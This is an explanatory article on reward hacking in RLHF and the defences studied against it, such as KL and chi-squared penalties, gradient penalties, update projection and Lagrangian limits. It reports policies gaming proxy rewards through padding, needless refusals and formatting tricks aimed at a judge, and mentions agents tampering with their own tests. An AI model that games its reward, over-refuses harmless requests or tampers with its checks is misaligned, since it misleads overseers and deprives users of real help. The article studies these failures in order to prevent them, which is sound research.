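# Constrained optimisation and feature-guided distillation against reward hacking in RLHF

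## Reward hacking in RLHF and where a defence can act

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which answers are better. Developers turn those judgements into a score and adjust the model until its answers score highly. The score only approximates what people want. With enough training, a model tends to find answers that raise the score without being any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

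Constrained optimisation defends against reward hacking by limiting something during training, such as how far the model may move from its starting point or how much reward it may collect from an unwanted feature. Feature-guided distillation selects answers the model already gives that score well for acceptable reasons, and trains the model to give more of them. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes both among four repairs for models that have already learned to hack their reward. It is a single preprint, and its experiments mainly use a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Limits on how far a model may move are much older and are part of nearly every RLHF recipe.

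### The three steps of RLHF

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard RLHF recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. The recipe starts from a base model, a network that has learned from web text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). If asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses, about 10,000 in the early recipe, and train the model to predict the responses. The training objective is still next-token prediction, applied to different text.

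The next step produces a reward model. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then take a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, fit it with an output that gives a single number, and train it to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

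$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training raises the probability that this formula gives to the choices the raters made. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. This complicates subtracting one reward model's score from another's.

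The last step is reinforcement learning proper. The language model is now a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most RLHF also charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step:

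$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and training shifts the split to 90–10, the policy is 0.37 nats from the reference. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though practitioners talk about it as one. In the order written above, the penalty is largest when the policy often gives responses that the reference would hardly ever give. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

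Two algorithms are most common in this last step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward still to come at each token. PPO makes a token more likely if the outcome is better than predicted and less likely if it is worse. Because PPO makes several updates from one batch of responses, it also tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, PPO stops moving the probability further in the same direction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, doesn't use the extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

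PPO's clipping restrains how far the policy moves in a single round of updates, while the KL penalty restrains its total movement since training began. If the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is small, the policy can still move far from its starting point through many small updates.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

RLHF training maximises the reward model's score. This score, the proxy reward, stands in for true quality, which nobody can observe directly. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a proxy misspecified if it ever ranks responses differently from the true objective. Practically every reward model is misspecified by that standard, so what matters in practice is whether training leads the policy to exploit those errors. They argue that strong optimisation makes this likely because it moves the policy towards kinds of response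 that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

Experimenters studying reward hacking need a stand-in for true quality, which they call the gold reward. It is often a larger reward model that takes no part in training the policy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise true quality, or that lower it. Wang and colleagues report that Joar Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which optimising the proxy must lower the expected true reward. The looser definition seems to fit language models better, since a padded answer may contain everything a short one does and only waste the reader's time.

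Reward hacking differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. As Lambert points out, a policy that hacks its reward can score well on prompts it has never seen, because it has become better at the proxy. Testing on new prompts therefore won't reveal the problem if the same reward model does the scoring.

### Padding, over-refusal and the synthetic test

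Padding is the best-documented form of reward hacking. Raters find complex answers hard to judge, and length looks like thoroughness, so longer answers win more comparisons and the reward model learns to favour length. Prasann Singhal and colleagues, whose study Wang and colleagues summarise, found that responses grew longer during training through repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases, and that length accounted for a large portion of the gains usually credited to RLHF. Some of the measured helpfulness that a defence removes may therefore have been padding. But some questions do need long answers, and a blunt penalty on length will make those answers worse.

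Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. In Lambert's example, a user asks how to kill a Linux process, that is, to stop a running program, and an early chat model replies that it could not help to harm processes "or any other living being". Reward hacking can plausibly produce this behaviour. A reward model trained on comparisons where refusals win on dangerous prompts comes to score refusal phrases highly in general, and the policy then uses them wherever a word like "kill" appears. Lambert is sceptical about blaming the training method alone. The system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) and the developers' own guidelines for the training data also contributed to such failures. A needless refusal counts as hacking where the reward model scores it above a good answer that the raters would have wanted, so a high rate of needless refusals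 doesn't prove hacking by itself.

In the synthetic setting, the experimenter can detect reward hacking without knowing what form it takes. One reward model, the gold model, serves as the ground truth, the policy trains on another, the proxy, and the experimenter tracks both scores. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and then falls, the policy is exploiting some error in the proxy. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with ordinary PPO had an average gold reward of 3.52 and a proxy reward 1.86 points higher. This gap depends on the scales of the two models, and each model's zero point is arbitrary, so it is safest to use the gap to compare training methods under the same pair of models. The gold model can also be wrong. If it shares the proxy's bias towards long answers, padding will raise both scores and look like an improvement.

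None of these forms directly measures sycophancy, the familiar problem of models telling users what they want to hear. They also leave out hacks that Wang and colleagues describe as going beyond the surface of the text, such as invented reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with the tests that an agent has to pass. Success against padding would be weak evidence that a defence can stop an agent from rewriting its own unit tests.

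### What experiments count as helpfulness

A defence could stop all hacking by making the model useless, so experiments also measure helpfulness, most commonly by win rate. A judge compares two models' responses to the same prompts, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that one model wins, with 50% meaning no difference. The judge is often another language model, such as GPT-4, because human raters cost more. Language-model judges have weaknesses too, and Wang and colleagues describe policies that exploit them through formatting, so win rates can reward the same tricks that a defence is meant to remove.

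Comparing responses of similar length removes the most obvious of these. Beigi and colleagues report a win rate matched on length, together with the rate at which a response is both longer and worse than the alternative, which was 0.42 for ordinary PPO. However, matching on length gives no credit for brevity. If a defence halves the length of every answer without changing its quality, users will probably be grateful, but the matched win rate may not move. Length matching also does not remove confident tone, flattery or heavy formatting.

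The usual measure of over-refusal is the share of plainly harmless prompts that the model refuses. The PPO-trained policy in *IR³* refused 23.4% of them. A model that agrees to everything would score perfectly, so this measure should be paired with the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, which was 89.8% for the same policy. Neither number measures the quality of the answers. Borderline replies are also hard to classify. For example, the reply about Linux processes opened with a refusal but then named several of the commands the user needed.

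Task accuracy can be measured without the judge. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Both can show whether a repair has damaged a model's knowledge or reasoning, but a model could pad every conversational reply, or refuse a fifth of harmless requests, and still keep its MMLU score. The scores can also mislead. Lambert warns that changing the prompt format can take a model from 60% to nearly zero on some tests. Test questions also leak into training data, and models score so close to the maximum on many benchmarks that the results barely distinguish them. The Allen Institute for AI found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of its evaluations for Olmo 3, its openly documented model, even with the set-up held constant. A claim that a defence lowered accuracy by half a point, or not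 at all, therefore needs repeated runs to support it.

### Choosing outputs: best-of-N and distillation

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but every query takes extra compute. The method can also return hacked responses, because it still selects for high proxy reward.

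Distillation, in the broad sense relevant to these defences, means training a model on selected outputs, often from a larger model but sometimes from the model itself. Lambert describes rejection sampling, the version that uses a reward model. The developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keeps the ones that score best, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those.

A developer who fine-tunes a model on its highest-scoring responses can select the top response for each prompt or the top responses overall. In Lambert's example with five prompts, the second rule selects two responses to one prompt and none to another. Any rule that discards low-scoring responses regardless of prompt can leave fewer training examples for the prompts on which the model does worst. Under either rule, if the score rewards padding, fine-tuning on the selected responses teaches the model to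 pad.

### Places to intervene

One defence is to limit how far the policy moves from its reference. Raising $\beta$ or stopping early keeps the policy closer to a model that had not yet learned the hack. Neither method requires knowing what the hack is, so both also hold back good changes. The question is how much real improvement a given limit prevents.

A developer who knows what is going wrong can limit the quantity responsible, such as average length or the reward earned from refusal phrases, and leave the rest of the policy's behaviour freer. An adjustable penalty weight, the multiplier, rises while the quantity is over its limit and falls once it is under. The developer sets the limit, which is often easier than guessing the right size for a fixed penalty. But the quantity has to be measurable during training, and limiting one quantity, such as length, does not prevent other problems,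 such as flattery.

A defence can also split the reward into contributions from separate features, then drop or subtract those that come from padding or needless caution. This could be the most precise approach, but it relies on someone correctly telling the bad features from the good. Beigi and colleagues rebuild the reward from the model's behaviour and split it with a network called a sparse autoencoder. They still need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked responses to find the features responsible, so somebody must already have noticed the hack.

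Finally, a developer can leave the reinforcement learning unchanged and choose the training examples, as in distillation. This is simpler to run, but it can only select from what the model already produces. If every sampled answer to a prompt is padded, the model has no unpadded answer to learn from.

In practice, the defences combine these approaches. The constrained method in *IR³* maximises the reward from acceptable features while capping the reward from hacking features and penalising KL divergence from the model under repair. The paper's feature-guided distillation uses the same split of the reward to choose training examples, so any mistake in identifying the hacking features affects both methods.

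## Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point

Keeping the policy close to its reference limits useful changes as well as reward hacking. For the standard KL penalty, a short formula gives the size of both effects.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

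where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write the KL divergence as an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second reaches its highest value, zero, when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

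The optimal policy therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer to a prompt 90% of the time and a padded one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the padded one 3. The odds of padding start at 1 to 9, and the optimal policy multiplies them by $e^{2/\beta}$.

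| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Share of padded answers | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 86% | 1.58 |

Now suppose the rare answer has no padding and deserves its score of 3 because it corrects a mistake in the plain answer. The formula uses only the reference probability and the score, so the shares stay the same. At $\beta = 2$, users get the better answer only 23% of the time, so the penalty makes the policy less helpful. Lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 0.5 would raise average quality from 1.46 to 2.72. But if the rare answer is padding with a true value of 0, and the plain answer is worth 1, the same change lowers average quality from 0.77 to 0.14. The right $\beta$ therefore depends on how many of the rare, high-scoring answers are good, which the developer doesn't know.

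The protection also depends on how rarely the reference produces the hack. A response with reference probability $q$ makes up more than half of the answers once its lead in reward exceeds $\beta\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. With $\beta = 1$, that is 2.2 points for a response that the reference gives 10% of the time, and 13.8 points for one that it gives once in a million. A KL penalty therefore protects well against gibberish and other responses that the reference almost never produces, but poorly against padding or needless caution, which a fine-tuned model may already produce fairly often.

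### Small steps and total drift

PPO's clipping limits only the size of each update. If $w_t$ is the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than predicted. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the expression stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, so the token no longer contributes anything to the update. If the advantage is negative, the same happens below 0.8. The clip exists because the batch came from a slightly older policy, and advantages estimated from it become unreliable as the current policy moves away. It isn't a hard wall, since updates made for other tokens change the same weights and can carry the ratio further.

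When PPO draws the next batch, the current policy becomes the new baseline and the clipping band moves with it. A token that starts at 10% probability can reach 12% in the first round and 14.4% in the second. After ten rounds it can reach 62% without any round exceeding its limit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting drift in OpenAI's GPT-3 models and found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They add that clipping slows this growth considerably.

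A KL penalty lets the policy drift in the same way if its reference moves. Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy so that the penalty doesn't come to dominate the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if training reaches the optimum at every stage, $i$ stages with penalty $\beta$ have the same optimum as one stage with penalty $\beta/i$. This is because each stage multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. In the example above, a cautious $\beta$ of 2 leads to 23% padded answers after the first stage, 45% after the second and 86% after the fourth.

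### Gold reward at a given distance

The formula for the optimum doesn't show whether a KL penalty works better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues' experiments are still the usual starting point, although their models are old and small. Their gold model was the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling.

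With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at the start and $b$ how fast exploitation reduces the gain. Quality under best-of-N peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats from the initial policy, then tested it at 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. A larger, six-billion-parameter policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked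 at almost the same distance. This suggests that the safe distance depends mostly on the reward model, though they tried only two policy sizes.

The same KL divergence can come with different amounts of exploitation under different training methods. PPO moved much further from the starting policy in KL divergence than best-of-N did for the same gain in proxy reward, and it eventually reached a higher gold reward. A KL budget that suits one method may therefore be wrong for another.

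Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty and varied the penalty's size in a separate set. At any distance from the initial policy, a penalty increased the proxy reward but brought no measurable improvement in gold reward. The penalised runs followed the same gold-reward curve as the others but settled at an earlier point on it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

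The newer experiments give some reason to take that warning seriously. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing RLHF methods, and stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. Adding a KL penalty still raised the three-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 44.2% to 52.8%, with smaller gains for two smaller models, which suggests that the penalty does more than early stopping. Clipping may explain part of the difference from the 2022 results. It was already slowing the drift in those PPO runs, but it has no effect in Ackermann and colleagues' runs because they make only one update per batch.

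Another option is to let the policy move and keep the reward model up to date with fresh human comparisons, though these are expensive. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that if training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single reward model. They assume, without testing it, that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round.

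### When the reward has a heavy tail

A small KL divergence limits how much probability the policy can shift, but not how high the shifted responses can score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can make the KL penalty useless. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and look at the tail of the reward under the reference policy. The tail is heavy if the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$ as $t$ grows.

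Their construction picks a very high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scores above it to $c/t$. Those responses score at least $t$, so the average reward goes up by about $c$ or more. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the reference policy exceeds $t$, the cost is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p(t)}\ \text{nats}.$$

Consider a reward gain of at least $c = 5$ points. With a heavy tail, $p(t) = 1/t^3$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.08 nats at a threshold of $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.00015 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the policy stays practically identical to the reference. With a light tail, $p(t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 5 nats however high the threshold.

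A policy of the first kind gives ordinary responses nearly all the time and, very rarely, a response with an extremely high score. If true utility has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can't change its average by much, so the policy's average proxy reward can grow without limit while its average true utility stays close to the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. In the formula for the optimum, $Z(x)$ becomes infinite, and no value of $\beta$ gives a best policy.

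The proof shows that such policies exist, but ordinary training may never find one. A reward with an upper limit rules them out, although an artificial limit can do harm where extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward for losses stopped at a fixed floor. They also prove that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true utility grow without limit.

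They then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with seven billion. Sampled scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. For Starling, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its reference and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a heavy tail could still exist further out.

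Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falling gold curves of 2022. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails instead. In their example, true utility follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error is zero for very good and very bad responses, and random with standard deviation 2 for middling ones. It averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, and selecting for them brings the average utility back to zero. Padding could plausibly work like this if reward models misjudge length most on answers of ordinary quality.

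### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become, so it charges little for making a very rare response thousands of times more common. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. In the earlier example, where padding rose from 10% to 45%, the KL divergence is about 0.4 and the chi-squared divergence is about 1.4. The chi-squared penalty is far harsher than the KL penalty on responses the reference hardly ever gives, but only moderately harsher on common ones.

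Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive this penalty from a definition of a reasonable proxy. They require the proxy and true rewards to have some positive correlation $\rho$ on responses from the reference policy. Training counts as reward hacking if it leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. Measuring each improvement over the reference in standard deviations of that reward on the reference's own responses, they prove that

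$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Suppose the policy has raised the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 1. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the guaranteed rise is only 0.07. When the right-hand side is negative, the bound does not guarantee any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

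In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues treated a large reward model as the true reward and trained against a smaller one. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared. The gap of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation for KL, so the stronger argument for chi-squared may be its stability. They also found that chi-squared worked over a wider range of penalty weights. That matters because they chose each best weight by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

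Huang and colleagues also proposed chi-squared regularisation for RLHF in 2024. Laidlaw and colleagues describe Huang and colleagues' work as mostly theoretical and say it uses an algorithm that learns directly from preference data, so it adds little evidence about the size of the gain.

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues argue for measuring distance over the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a controller whose proxy reward counted the cost of insulin could give slightly less insulin than the reference controller at each step. Its actions stayed close to the reference's while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions, whether by KL or chi-squared divergence, failed to improve on the reference, but penalising differences in the states reached worked well.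 The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they may differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Distance from what the reward model has seen

The reference policy only approximates the region where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models that region directly by giving the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the responses it was trained on. A response is unsupported if it contains even one token that, according to this output, would never come next in those training responses. When supported responses were compared with the initial model's, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time. For unsupported responses, agreement was 58.1%, not far above chance, and these responses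 became more common as training went on.

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation changes the part of PPO that predicts future reward. It assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. The policy then learns to avoid unsupported tokens, but the method doesn't limit how far it can move among supported ones. In theory, the method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

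Dai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with a gold model built on Llama 3 8B. At all three proxy sizes, their method reached a higher gold reward than PPO with a KL penalty, PPO with a cap on proxy reward, and two methods that combine several reward models. Its gold reward kept rising at KL distances where that of the KL-penalised runs had already begun to fall. This is fairly direct evidence that a limit around the starting point blocks some safe improvements.

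The method assumes that the reward model is right about the kinds of response it has seen. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model can get preferences wrong on its own training data. Padding is a likely example, because long-winded answers are common in preference data and every token in them would count as supported. They also note that a prompt unlike those in the training data may have no supported answers.

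Another objection to KL penalties is that they work on token probabilities, so a policy can be penalised for a change in wording that leaves the meaning alone. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* and measure distance inside their reward model, InfoRM, instead. InfoRM compresses each response into a short list of numbers. It is trained to keep information that helps predict which response people preferred and as little else about the text as possible, in the hope of discarding cues such as length.

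In this compressed space, the responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked lay far from the fine-tuned model's responses, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close. Miao and colleagues report the pattern across four language models and 15 datasets. To measure how far a response $z$ lies from the fine-tuned model's responses, they use the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

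where $\mu$ is the average position of those responses and $\Sigma$ describes how widely they spread in each direction. A shift along a direction in which responses normally vary a lot adds little to the distance. Their penalty subtracts reward from responses that lie far out. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, InfoRM did better than a standard reward model, and the penalty improved results further. Beigi and colleagues use InfoRM as one of the baselines for IR³.

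The same distance can also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues flag a response if fewer than 1% of the fine-tuned model's responses should lie that far out, and track whether the flagged share grows during training. This check could flag an unusually good answer, and it would miss a hack that the fine-tuned model already produces. Miao and colleagues also use GPT-4 both to label hacked responses and to judge the final models, so neither step would catch a hack that GPT-4 rates as good.

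### Limiting the updates themselves

Two methods from 2026 drop the idea of distance and restrict the changes that training can make. Ackermann and colleagues start from the observation that true quality should change gradually between similar responses. If a small change makes the proxy reward shoot up, the proxy has probably made a mistake. One example is an automated judge that gives full marks to a wrong answer because of its formatting. They therefore steer training away from such sharp peaks with a penalty on the size of the gradient, the vector that gives the direction and steepness of the next improvement:

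$$\max_{\phi}\ J(\phi) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi} J(\phi)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model's weights, $J$ for its average proxy reward and $\gamma$ for the strength of the penalty. Applying the penalty requires computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it and computing the gradient again to estimate how quickly it is changing. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in the mathematics runs, where generating the responses took over seven seconds.

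The experiments compared the gradient penalty with a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the reward came from either a language-model judge or a fixed rule that checks the final answer and its format.

| Test and model size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
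| AlpacaFarm win rate, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, judge as reward, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy, judge as reward, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy, rule as reward, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, rule as reward, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

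The larger GSM8K model solved 37.5% of the problems before training, but its accuracy fell to 1.9% after training with a judge as reward and no penalty. In these runs, policies learned to raise the judge's scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty and the gradient penalty both prevented the collapse, and the gradient penalty gave the better result. The rule-based rows give a rare direct measurement of how much a KL penalty can reduce accuracy when the reward is hard to exploit. The penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by nearly eight points and barely changed the larger model's.

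Ackermann and colleagues also explain why resetting the reference can help in practice, even though in theory it only weakens the penalty. They found that late in each stage, once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. On a summarisation task, resets raised the gold-judged win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed $\beta$ did as well. Resets did not improve the largest Qwen model in that test, which already had a win rate of 82.5%.

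The mathematical argument behind the gradient penalty assumes that responses vary continuously, but text doesn't. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong. They haven't observed this, but a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers of every kind could produce such a region. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements, so those win rates can't reveal a hack that exploits its biases.

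Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested the gradient penalty on a harder case. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, planted a loophole in the prompts, and measured true reward with the loophole removed. All their runs included a small KL penalty. With ordinary reinforcement learning, true reward fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With the gradient penalty, it was 0.39 after one pass but also zero after two. Deng and colleagues ran the gradient penalty as a baseline for their own method, and more tuning might have improved its results, but a true reward of zero is hard to attribute to poor tuning alone.

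Deng and colleagues' alternative limits the direction of updates. They first fine-tune the model briefly on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes. Singular value decomposition splits that change into directions, ranked by how much of it each accounts for, and they keep the top 1, 5 or 10. During reinforcement learning, they project every gradient onto these directions, giving more weight to the higher-ranked ones, and discard the rest of the gradient. The idea came from comparing two training runs. In a clean run, the main direction of change at step 20 had a similarity of around 0.8 to the one at step 80, where 1 means identical. In a run that learned the loophole, the similarity was about 0.2 lower on average and close to zero in some layers.

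With the projection, true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53, slightly above ordinary training's best of 0.505. The policy therefore learned the task about as well and did not lose it. However, Deng and colleagues report that the runs with 5 and 10 directions stayed free of hacking only until about step 200. At their batch size, two passes through the data take roughly 190 steps, so the two-pass scores may have been measured just before those runs began to exploit the loophole. The run with a single direction stayed free of hacking for the full 400 steps, but the policy had less room to learn. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They tested one small model and one kind of loophole, and the method requires clean worked examples of the task, which are easier to find for mathematics than for open-ended conversation.

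## Holding a measured quantity under a limit

If a developer can put a number on the hack, the limit can apply to that number instead of the policy's movement. Length is easy to count, and a second trained model can score something vaguer, such as harmfulness. Let $c(x,y)$ be the amount of the unwanted quantity in a response, which the literature calls its cost, and let $d$ be the highest average the developer will accept. The problem is then

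$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d,$$

with both averages taken over prompts and the policy's own responses. Most versions keep a KL penalty as well.

### How the multiplier works

Reinforcement learning pushes up a single number, so the reward and the limit have to go into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

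The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of cost lowers $L$. Training searches for the policy that maximises $L$ and the multiplier that minimises it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is below the limit, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda=0$ and the penalty disappears.

In practice the two searches alternate. The policy generates a batch of responses and PPO updates it using $r-\lambda c$ as the reward. The developer's code then measures the average cost $\hat c$ and adjusts the multiplier:

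$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat c-d)\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 0.2, the step size $\eta$ is 0.5 and the multiplier starts at zero.

| Step | Measured cost | Distance from the limit | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.60 |

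The multiplier keeps rising in the third step even though the cost has been falling, because 0.3 is still over the limit. By the fourth step the cost is 0.1, half the limit, but the multiplier has barely moved. If the cost stayed there, the multiplier would need another twelve steps to reach zero, and training would penalise the policy throughout. This delay causes much of the trouble with the method.

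### When a fixed penalty gives the same policy

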